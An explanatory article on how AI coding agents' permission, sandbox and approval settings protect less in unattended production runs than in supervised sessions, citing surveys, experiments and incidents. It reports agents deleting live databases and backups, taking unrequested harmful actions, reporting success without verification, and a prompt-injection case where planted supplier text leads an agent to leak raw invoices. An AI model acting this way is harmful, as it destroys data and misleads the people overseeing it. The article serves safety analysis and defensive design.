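# Agent safety settings in coding sessions and in unattended production

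## What changes between a coding session and a production run?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The software around the model runs those actions and applies rules about which are allowed. Developers call this software an agent framework, though much of the research literature calls it a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. Every framework ships with default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. These defaults determine when the agent must ask for permission, what its commands can reach and when it has to stop.

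Many of these defaults suit a coding session, in which a developer is present and can review, correct or stop the agent. The same frameworks also run agents unattended, with no one available to respond while the agent works. Some unattended runs touch production systems, which customers or other users depend on. When an agent moves from a coding session to an unattended production run, an unchanged setting can lose most of its protective effect.

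### The loop and its settings

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The safety part of the harness varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, has limits on cost and steps. Codex CLI combines policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and restrictions that the operating system enforces.

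Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle an agent follows. The framework sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call requests a single action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a request to another program. The framework runs each call that its settings permit and returns the output to the model, which then chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, a request to fix failing tests takes four turns: the agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports success. If the settings forbid a call, the run continues. The model receives the refusal as that call's result and typically tries another approach or reports that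 it could not proceed.

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from a UT Austin course, reduces permission systems to the questions of what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The permission mode sets the default for when it must ask. In Claude Code's Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt. Another mode also accepts file edits, and a third, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines, allows nearly everything. Rules adjust the default for matching calls. An allow rule approves them in advance, a deny rule refuses them, and an ask rule forces a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, deny rules apply in every mode. But they match the text of a command, so according to the UT Austin slides, a rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf` does not stop a script that deletes the same files.

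The sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network and processes that the agent's commands can reach, whatever the command looks like. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex applies a sandbox by default and asks for permission when the agent needs to go beyond it. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default.

What an agent can do also depends on its credentials. An agent with a database password can do whatever the password permits. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed, for computer systems in general, that a program should have no access by default and only the privileges its job requires. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents routinely do the opposite, because on installation they inherit the files, passwords and network access of the person who runs them.

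Anthropic's developer kit sets no limit on turns or spending by default, although the company recommends a budget for production agents. Logging creates a record that can be reviewed later, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rated ten security mechanisms in 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 implementations, of which 109 are off until somebody switches them on. That count slightly overstates the problem because 26 of the 109 are automatic approval, which is safer left off. Without automatic approval, 83 of 175 protections start switched off. The proportion across the field is uncertain because the ratings left 112 of the 400 agent-mechanism combinations unresolved, more than half of them in closed-source products.

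### One task, two runs

A hypothetical example shows how an agent's safety can depend on where it runs, even when its settings stay the same. A web shop's team asks an agent to "fix the failing database migration". A migration is a file of commands that changes the structure of a database. The team uses the same configuration everywhere. The permission mode accepts file edits, an allow rule covers all shell commands, deny rules block a few disasters such as wiping the home directory, and an ask rule covers `git push`, which publishes code. The sandbox is off. There is no limit on turns or spending, the framework saves a transcript, and the agent uses whatever credentials its environment contains.

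This is loose but plausible. The UT Austin instructor's own laptop settings automatically approve every shell command and file edit, and rely on about twenty deny rules.

In the coding session, a developer watches the agent work on a git branch, a separate line of the code's history. The database is a disposable copy on the developer's laptop. In the production run, a scheduler starts the agent at two in the morning in headless mode, the framework's non-interactive mode. The job's environment contains the address and password of the live database.

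A coding session and a production run differ before the model does anything. In a coding session, Claude Code shows a dialog asking the developer to accept a project folder before it loads some of the configuration stored there. This safeguard depends on a person to answer, and non-interactive runs skip the dialog. Anthropic warns in its guide to these runs that they execute a project's automatic scripts and connect its tool servers even in a folder that nobody has trusted.

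Next the agent reads the migration file and the error log. No setting restricts this in either run. In the daytime coding session, the developer has some idea where the log came from and would notice an odd passage in it. The night job may read a log that contains text customers typed into a form, and nobody is watching to catch an odd passage.

The agent then edits the migration file, and the permission mode accepts the edit in both runs. If the night job works in a repository where the old version is committed, git preserves that version just as it does in the session, so the night run is equally protected.

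The agent next runs the migration, which fails because an earlier attempt left the database half changed. The migration tool's error message suggests a reset, which empties the database and rebuilds it from the migration files. The allow rule covers the reset and no deny rule matches, so the agent runs it. On the laptop, this deletes some test records, which a script can recreate in a minute. At night, it deletes the shop's customer and order records, and recovering them depends on the backups.

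After the reset, the migration succeeds because the empty database has no rows that could conflict with it. The tests pass too. The agent gets the same signal of success in both runs, and only the developer, who opens the application, might notice something the tests don't measure.

Finally, the agent tries to push its fix, and the ask rule applies for the first time. In the coding session, the developer reads the changes and approves the push. In the night run, nobody is there to approve it, so Claude Code blocks it. The push is the only action the settings stop that night, and a colleague could have reversed it in the morning. The transcript records the full reset command with the correct time, but nobody reads it for six hours.

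The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes a similar real case, based on the affected developer's own report. On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database structure of the developer's personal project. It ran a comparison command from the database toolkit Prisma with the live database's address in place of a scratch database's. Prisma emptied the live database, removing all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent production access and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

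Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains why no warning appeared. Prisma wipes its scratch database at the start of every run without a prompt, because a scratch database is meant to be wiped. Madden, writing for Prisma's maker, blames tools in general for such losses and recommends the company's new version, which has no reset command and no scratch database. The company has a clear commercial interest in this account, but the mechanism is specific and fits the incident, in which the harm depended on the database address the command was given.

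Prisma had already added a check for agents in August 2025. It blocks a recognised agent from forcing a database reset until a user consents. According to Prisma, the check applies to any database, including a throwaway copy. The agent must therefore establish whether the database is for development or production before it asks for consent, according to Prisma's documentation. The check does not provide that information, which has to come from a person who knows which database the address refers to.

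### Two meanings of "production"

People use "production" for two situations. In one, the agent runs unattended as a service or a scheduled job. In the other, a developer's agent reaches a live system, perhaps while the developer is present. The night job in the example combines the two.

The best-known accidents belong to the second situation. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, a site founded by Alexey Grigorev. During a server migration, Claude Code ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that creates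 and removes cloud infrastructure, and deleted both the live system and its backups.

In these cases and in the Prisma incident, a developer was using the agent for their own task, and the data was lost even with a person nearby. These cases are weaker evidence of how often unattended services fail, because they became public largely through individual developers' reports, and a company whose overnight job fails may have little reason to report it.

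Most deployments fall between a coding session on a laptop and an unattended overnight job. Continuous integration (CI) jobs automatically build and test code whenever it changes. A background coding agent works on its own copy of a repository, often on a cloud machine, while its user does something else. The table shows where each case usually falls, though adding a single credential can change that.

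| Case | Can a responsible person answer during the run? | What live systems can the agent reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding session with a local database | Yes | Usually none |
| Developer's agent with production credentials | Yes | The developer's live systems |
| CI job that tests code | No | Usually none, apart from services whose secrets the job holds |
| CI job that deploys code | No | The system it deploys to |
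| Background coding agent | Sometimes, after a delay | Usually none until it publishes or merges code |
| Overnight research agent | Usually not | Shared computers and paid services, including other people's jobs |
| Customer-facing agent | Rarely; the customer can reply but cannot approve for the company | Customer accounts, orders or messages |
| Nightly repair job from the example | No | The live database |

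Customer-facing agents are an awkward case because somebody is present in every conversation, but that person may want a refund the company would refuse. The customer's answer therefore cannot replace the operator's approval. Research agents are awkward for a different reason. They may never interact with a customer, but they can still delete a colleague's experiment or spend a month's budget overnight.

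### Five differences and a claim

The two runs differed in five respects, and each can change without the others:

- Feedback. A developer sees results that the tests do not measure. An unattended agent has only the checks that somebody built in advance. Anthropic's glossary calls a check that the agent can run itself a prerequisite for unattended runs.
- Approval. A prompt can protect only if somebody who understands the request is there to answer it.
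- Reversibility. Git can restore a file, but it cannot restore a customer record or recall an email.
- Source of inputs. Developers mostly choose what an agent reads during a session. A service may read text from strangers, including prompt injection, text written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.
- Monitoring. In a session the person who can stop the agent is also watching it. An unattended run needs an alarm and someone to receive it.

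Together they suggest that a default can be safe only in the environment its designers chose it for. The UT Austin instructor's explanation for the loose settings on his laptop is a small piece of evidence. He says he commits and pushes everything he cares about and reviews the changes, so "the compensating controls are habits, not the config". Copying the config file to a server wouldn't copy those habits. Anthropic makes a similar connection in its documentation, where it requires a container or other isolated environment for the setup that skips permission checks in a fully unattended run.

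The constructed example illustrates the claim but does not prove it. The claim also does not mean that settings are unimportant. Zhu and colleagues ran six coding agents in fresh, isolated containers, planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with, and changed one setting at a time. With automatic approval on, 95.6% of the checks for harmful effects were positive, compared with 29.2% when a second model reviewed the agents' requests. The surroundings stayed the same, so the difference came from the setting. The experiment did not test the claim directly, which would require keeping the setting fixed while moving the agent from a disposable database to a live one.

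Hard boundaries are the most promising counterexample. In the same experiment, cutting off network access reduced harmful effects from 57.1% to 0.8%, and this kind of boundary works without a person present. It would have kept the night job away from the shop's database, but it would also have prevented the job from repairing anything there. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of legitimate task checks the agents passed fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely on work that needed the network.

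## What feedback does a production run lack?

An agent can correct a mistake only if it gets some sign of it during the run. In a coding session, several such signs arrive within seconds or minutes. On a live system, many actions return only a confirmation that they happened.

### Signals in a coding session

The quickest signal comes from the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, usually within seconds, and reports the line at fault. Tests check whether the code does what a programmer specified, and they can take longer. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a project whose unit tests take about five and a half minutes. The agent can read both signals without help, so it can attempt a repair and rerun the check until it passes.

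Other feedback has to come from a person. A developer who reads the diff, which lists the lines an edit added and removed, can see whether the agent changed the wrong file or did more than the task required. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the most common reason developers interrupted Claude Code, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. That help can come early, because the median stretch of work before the agent stops is about 45 seconds. A colleague may also review the code before it joins the project's main version, and can catch code that compiles and passes its tests but solves the wrong problem.

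| Feedback in a coding session | Usual delay | Errors it catches | Nearest substitute in an unattended production run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | Seconds | Invalid code, missing names, mismatched types | The receiving program rejects a malformed request, but accepts a well-formed wrong one |
| Failing test | Seconds to minutes | Behaviour that breaks a written expectation | Automatic checks on results, if somebody built them |
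| Diff | Immediate, once somebody looks | Edits in the wrong place or beyond the task | A record of changed data, if the system keeps one |
| Developer's correction | Seconds to minutes | Misunderstood goals, missing context | Nothing during the run |
| Review before merging | Hours to days | Poor design, solutions to the wrong problem | Nothing, unless the operator holds the output for review |

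A hypothetical refund error shows how much delayed feedback matters. In a coding session, an agent edits the function that calculates refunds and mistakenly makes it refund the full £400 when a customer returns one £40 item from a £400 order. A test expects 40, receives 400 and fails within seconds. The failure message contains both numbers, and the agent fixes the function before the mistake affects any real refunds.

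In production, an agent handles a refund request on its own and credits the wrong order. The payment service accepts the refund because the order exists and the amount does not exceed its value. The agent reports the case closed. Three weeks later, the customer who is still waiting for the money complains. The complaint doesn't identify the faulty step, and it reaches a support worker long after the run has ended. If the agent handles 200 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it has made about 42 wrong refunds by then. Customers also have little reason to report errors in their favour, such as receiving £400 instead of £40.

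*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure at a simulated seller of computer parts. Three models searched for graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", but the database listed the brand as "VortexLabs". The search returned an empty list, and the models reported that the shop did not carry the cards. A misspelled name in code often produces an error message, but an empty list is a valid search result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty list as a possible error and searched by product name instead, so a more capable model can compensate for some missing feedback. Even so, GPT-5.2, the best model the researchers tested in December 2025, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks, though newer models have since replaced it.

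### How far the case of software carries over

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that software suits agents unusually well because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Model developers use such checks as a training signal, and the agent can use them again during a run. Legal work lacks this advantage because a qualified practitioner has to judge the result. Long-term planning lacks it too, since nobody can look up the best plan and an early error affects every later step.

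*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with teams that run agents, describes coding agents as a rare case in which compilers and tests can verify the work. Most of the other agents had no fast automatic feedback. One team that automates insurance work learned of errors through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

A program can check some other work automatically, such as whether accounts balance or whether a delivery address exists. But a check on the final answer can miss a failure in how the agent reached it. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark modelled on the identity checks that businesses run on their customers. Between 31% and 49% of the correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the prescribed verification tools. A check on the answer would have passed all of these runs,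 although the bank or business needs the verification as much as the answer. A program could catch this failure by looking for the missing tool calls, if someone thought to include that check.

Software also loses part of its advantage once it is live. *AllPath* (2026) lists 20 defects and incidents from a trading agent that revises its own strategies on a practice account. Review before merging caught 13, and six appeared only in operation. A backtest, which replays a strategy on past market data, would not have revealed any of the six. In one case, four strategies ran for days without their stop-losses, the orders meant to limit a loss, while every page of the interface showed the strategies as normal.

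Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reports 22 failures in a personal-assistant system that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output found about 70% of them, and the system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu included only failures that had occurred while every automatic indicator looked healthy. In one case, a logging bug stored a web server's error page where the system expected source material. The model turned the page into an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent the made-up analysis to the user as a routine digest.

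An agent is therefore safer when a program can check its work before that work takes effect, whether or not the work is software. Code on a branch can usually be checked this way, and a draft invoice might be too. A change to live data often can't be, even when a coding agent makes it.

### How long teams let agents run

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how teams respond to this shortage of feedback. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot phase.

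Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows that developers had defined in advance. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and it confined the agent to a sandbox with automatic tests.

Most respondents also had people judge the results. The study reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but this figure comes from about 23 of 31 respondents who said they used it. The question allowed several answers, so human evaluation may not have been their main method. About half used a second model as a judge, usually alongside people, and 42% used fixed rules.

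These answers suggest that most teams did not trust their agents with long unattended runs, but distrust is probably not the whole explanation. The interviewed teams also limited steps to keep response times down, and 92.5% of the surveyed systems served people, who may intervene because they are using the product. Short runs also don't require constant supervision. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, some of them overnight, and people often checked the output before acting on it.

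The researchers recruited their sample largely through their professional networks and events about agents, and they advise against treating the percentages, which describe 2025, as estimates for the whole field. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, based on 1,340 responses from late November and early December that year, found a similar pattern. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% recorded what their agents did in some form, but only 44.8% evaluated the agents' live work. A record becomes feedback only when a person or program evaluates it. LangChain sells tools for both recording and evaluation, so it benefits from drawing attention to the gap.

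Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents in February 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were less involved where a run was likely to have more steps. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering.

These numbers count individual calls, which Anthropic could not link into runs, so they cannot be used to confirm or overturn the ten-step result. A model classified the calls, and the company could not see whether a customer reviewed the work later. In Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions, the 99.9th percentile for the length of a stretch of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Only about one stretch in a thousand lasted that long, and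 these sessions had a user. Step limits may have loosened since the 2025 survey, but ordinary use had changed little.

### What a check every ten steps would change

Small error rates matter more as runs get longer. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent performs each one correctly 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For a group of ten steps, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so nearly 10% of such groups contain an error.

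Now add a check after every ten steps. Its value depends on what happens when it finds an error:

| After each group of ten steps | Chance that all 50 steps end up correct |
|---|---|
| No check | 61% |
| A perfect check stops the run if it finds an error | 61% |
| A perfect check, and the agent may redo the group once | 96% |
| A check that finds half of the faulty groups, and the agent may redo the group once | 76% |

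Stopping doesn't make the agent more accurate, but it prevents an error from spreading for more than nine further steps. Redoing the work raises the success rate because a group fails only if both attempts fail. That happens about 0.9% of the time (0.096 × 0.096), so five groups all succeed with a probability of 0.991⁵. Redoing the work adds about five steps on average, and the agent must be able to undo the faulty steps.

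The calculation assumes that every step has the same 1% chance of failure, whatever happened before it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether a constant failure rate fits the results of nine models, all well behind current ones, on artificial tasks. Success fell roughly as the formula predicts in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. But within long runs, average accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

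The departure from independence was clearest in a task that required agents to use tool calls to follow a hidden chain. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step runs but 13% of the sixteen-step runs. If the steps had been independent, it should have completed about 76% of the longer runs (0.87 squared).

The 61% figure can also be too pessimistic when errors depend on one another. If an agent misreads its task in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no other errors, its average reliability per step is 99%, and 99% of its runs contain no error. Retries help most when errors are accidental slips. Here, retrying ten steps of the failed run would probably fail too, because the agent would start from the same misreading.

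Checks can be fast in some settings. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) reports checks on a model's reasoning that took about 22 to 25 milliseconds each, but notes that the model must also be able to recover from the errors they detect. Every row of the table except the first depends on a check that can distinguish a right step from a wrong one. On a live system, the agent may not have access to the evidence needed to do that.

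### What restricted access hides

Pinto followed Claude Code through eight database incidents in ten days. The system under repair sent marketing messages for a large technology company. In development the agent had everything a developer has: the whole repository, local logs, tests and a local database. It had only three partial channels into production:

- It could search logs, except for the indexed ones, which required a browser login.
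- It could write read-only database queries, but a person had to run them and return the results.
- It could use `kubectl`, the command-line tool for managing the company's servers, without permission to enter the database or restart anything.

This was enough for three incidents. The other five arose only when many operations ran at the same time, and all five were misdiagnosed at first. A test on a laptop could not reproduce them because the laptop lacked the production load and the connections to outside services.

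In several incidents, operations blocked one another by holding locks, which stop two operations from changing the same data at once. The agent could not see which operation held a lock, and by the time a person had run the agent's query, the lock might be gone. In another incident, two operations were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The database had logged the complete cycle, but the agent could read only the application's log, which cut the message off before it named the other participants. During a slowdown that lasted several days, the agent proposed and discarded six explanations before it found the bottleneck, a limit on how many items one process handled at a time. The agent could have read the limit in a configuration file, but only live measurements would have shown that the system was hitting it.

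The agent had no way to test a diagnosis before releasing a fix, so it often learned that the diagnosis was wrong when the fix failed. Each release took about twelve minutes to go through the pipeline. At one point, the agent had to write a small program and have it released to production just to inspect the locks.

Pinto concludes that limited access held the agent back more than poor reasoning did. The evidence for that ranking is thin. Four of the five difficult incidents also involved a reasoning error, and an open-weights model from DeepSeek, rather than a frontier model, handled about 79% of the model calls. The person who directed the agent also worked for the company and later classified the errors. The study did not test the same agent with better access. It does document, for each incident, which facts the agent lacked and how much effort it took to obtain them. An unattended agent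 would have had less information, because nobody would have been there to run the 28 queries it wrote for the production database.

The restrictions guard against losses like the one the night job caused, and the company protected its systems from people in much the same way. But they can also prevent an agent from seeing that it did something wrong. An agent without access to the orders table cannot empty it, but also cannot notice that its last change left half the orders without an address.

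Separating read access from write access eases this conflict. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents to reading. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation services. Its agents can read production data but not alter it, they write code only in an isolated copy of the repository, and engineers review their findings. For databases, Pinto proposes an audited, read-only interface to live locks and queries, with a recorder that preserves each deadlock report in full.

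Even an agent with read-only access may expose confidential or sensitive material. Among the agents for which teams answered a question about data in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% retrieved such material. A read-only agent also cannot test what a proposed change would do. A sandbox allows that test, but only under the conditions somebody recreated in it. In the message-sending system, those conditions left out the load that caused the failures. To supply the missing load, Pinto suggests replaying recorded production traffic in a separate environment, where a wrong fix would fail without delaying anybody's messages.

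## How much does a human approval prompt protect?

A permission prompt lets a developer catch a mistake before it takes effect. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 deployed agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that no model can fully replace the person who answers them, because only the user knows what they wanted.

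An unattended run loses whatever protection approval prompts provide. In the experiments so far, people who saw ordinary prompts refused between 14% and 60% of the requests they should have refused.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests gradually stop checking them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Wang and colleagues, one task such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of prompts. Most are probably for routine commands, so a developer who reads every one spends a lot of time and rarely finds anything wrong. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

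Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier company post reported 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent writes before it starts work.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic counts 5% of these rules that allow any shell command and another 43% that allow an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter permits almost anything, because it runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files.

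*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those 105, and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. The collection contains only reports of damage, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because attentive developers would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and developers approve all the others. A developer who catches all five approves 99.5% of requests, and one who misses four of them approves 99.9%. Because these rates are so close, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous to measure attention.

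### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment that met this condition. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when a tester approved it.

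The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that reviews actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed, so both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

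Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even near the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

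With this many testers, chance can't explain the low detection rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. It is less clear whether the testers behaved as developers do on their own projects. They had none of their own code or customers at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't separate these opposing effects.

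Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it tested its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default for many customers. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands. It leaves out how many harmless commands each side would have blocked, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Even so, these objections can't easily explain a gap of 800 to 6. The gap is good evidence that people who click through prompts in unfamiliar code miss most dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about a developer who reads one request carefully because it concerns the company's live database. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the classifier is arguably a regression for people who approve every action with care. In its August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production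 infrastructure themselves.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A fully reversible change to a local scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10.

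At severity 7 or above, Anthropic found a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Manual approval did worse at every severity level the company tested.

This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. Developers who work on production systems may be more likely to keep manual approval, and their mistakes can do more damage whichever mode they use. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags, and that number could differ between the modes.

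An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the safety system flags all 24 in each mode. If it flags 380 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 1,000 classifier sessions, 2.4% do. These match the published percentages, even though both modes are equally safe in this example. Nothing indicates that this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing the harm rate across all sessions or randomly assigning users to modes.

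### Independent evidence

People in another study caught more than Anthropic's testers did, under easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of these seven. The one they missed most often was mild, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of them allowed. They refused about 68% of the other six.

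Another 35 participants could first write rules to allow a type of action, forbid it or require a prompt. Of their 140 rules, 114 required a prompt. They approved 66.8% of the prompts for the seven unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among participants who were prompted for every action. They also received fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, so a shorter queue did not in itself make people more careful. The comparison has weaknesses because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rule-writing group and each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared.

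A prompt can also lack the information a careful reader needs to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so the user could spot the problem only by looking at the earlier steps.

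The researchers tested four approval prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth design, which connected those facts in a statement of the action's combined effect, lowered the rate to 24.2%, though the difference between this design and the one with the plain log could be due to chance.

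With the best design, which gave people better information, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt. People also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests instead of 8.3%. Few developers would accept this for every command when a task involves dozens of prompts.

| Study and type of prompt | People | Unsafe or unrequested actions among the requests | Share of those actions refused |
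|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt in a coding session | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of combined effect | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, plain-language description of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The studies used different people, tasks and definitions of a bad action, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Differences in the proportion of bad requests probably explain some of the gap. Someone who sees an unsafe request every other time has good reason to keep checking, while a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. Anthropic's experiment is the closest to real work in its proportion of bad requests.

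Surveys suggest that developers' attention varies by person and by request. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so an average approval rate may understate how closely people check dangerous requests.

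In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code reviewers were almost as likely to do this as the others (61% compared with 67%). Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to do it than those who had not (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

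Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports. None of these studies measured how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. A company could find out by planting known errors in its agents' output and checking whether the people in charge notice, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

### Plans, interruptions and results

Developers do more than answer prompts to keep an agent under control. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers and identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result.

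A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the agent's purpose in words, which the developer can compare with what they wanted. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` reveals almost nothing, because the script can contain anything. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show how much harm their rejections prevent, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

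To interrupt an agent, developers also need to know what it was supposed to do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching therefore seems better for catching an agent that is gradually drifting from its task than for stopping a deletion that takes less than a second.

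Developers seem to rely more on watching the agent as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers Anthropic's February usage study, reports that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions. That share rose with experience, and so did interruptions, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Developers who refuse few prompts can therefore still be supervising actively.

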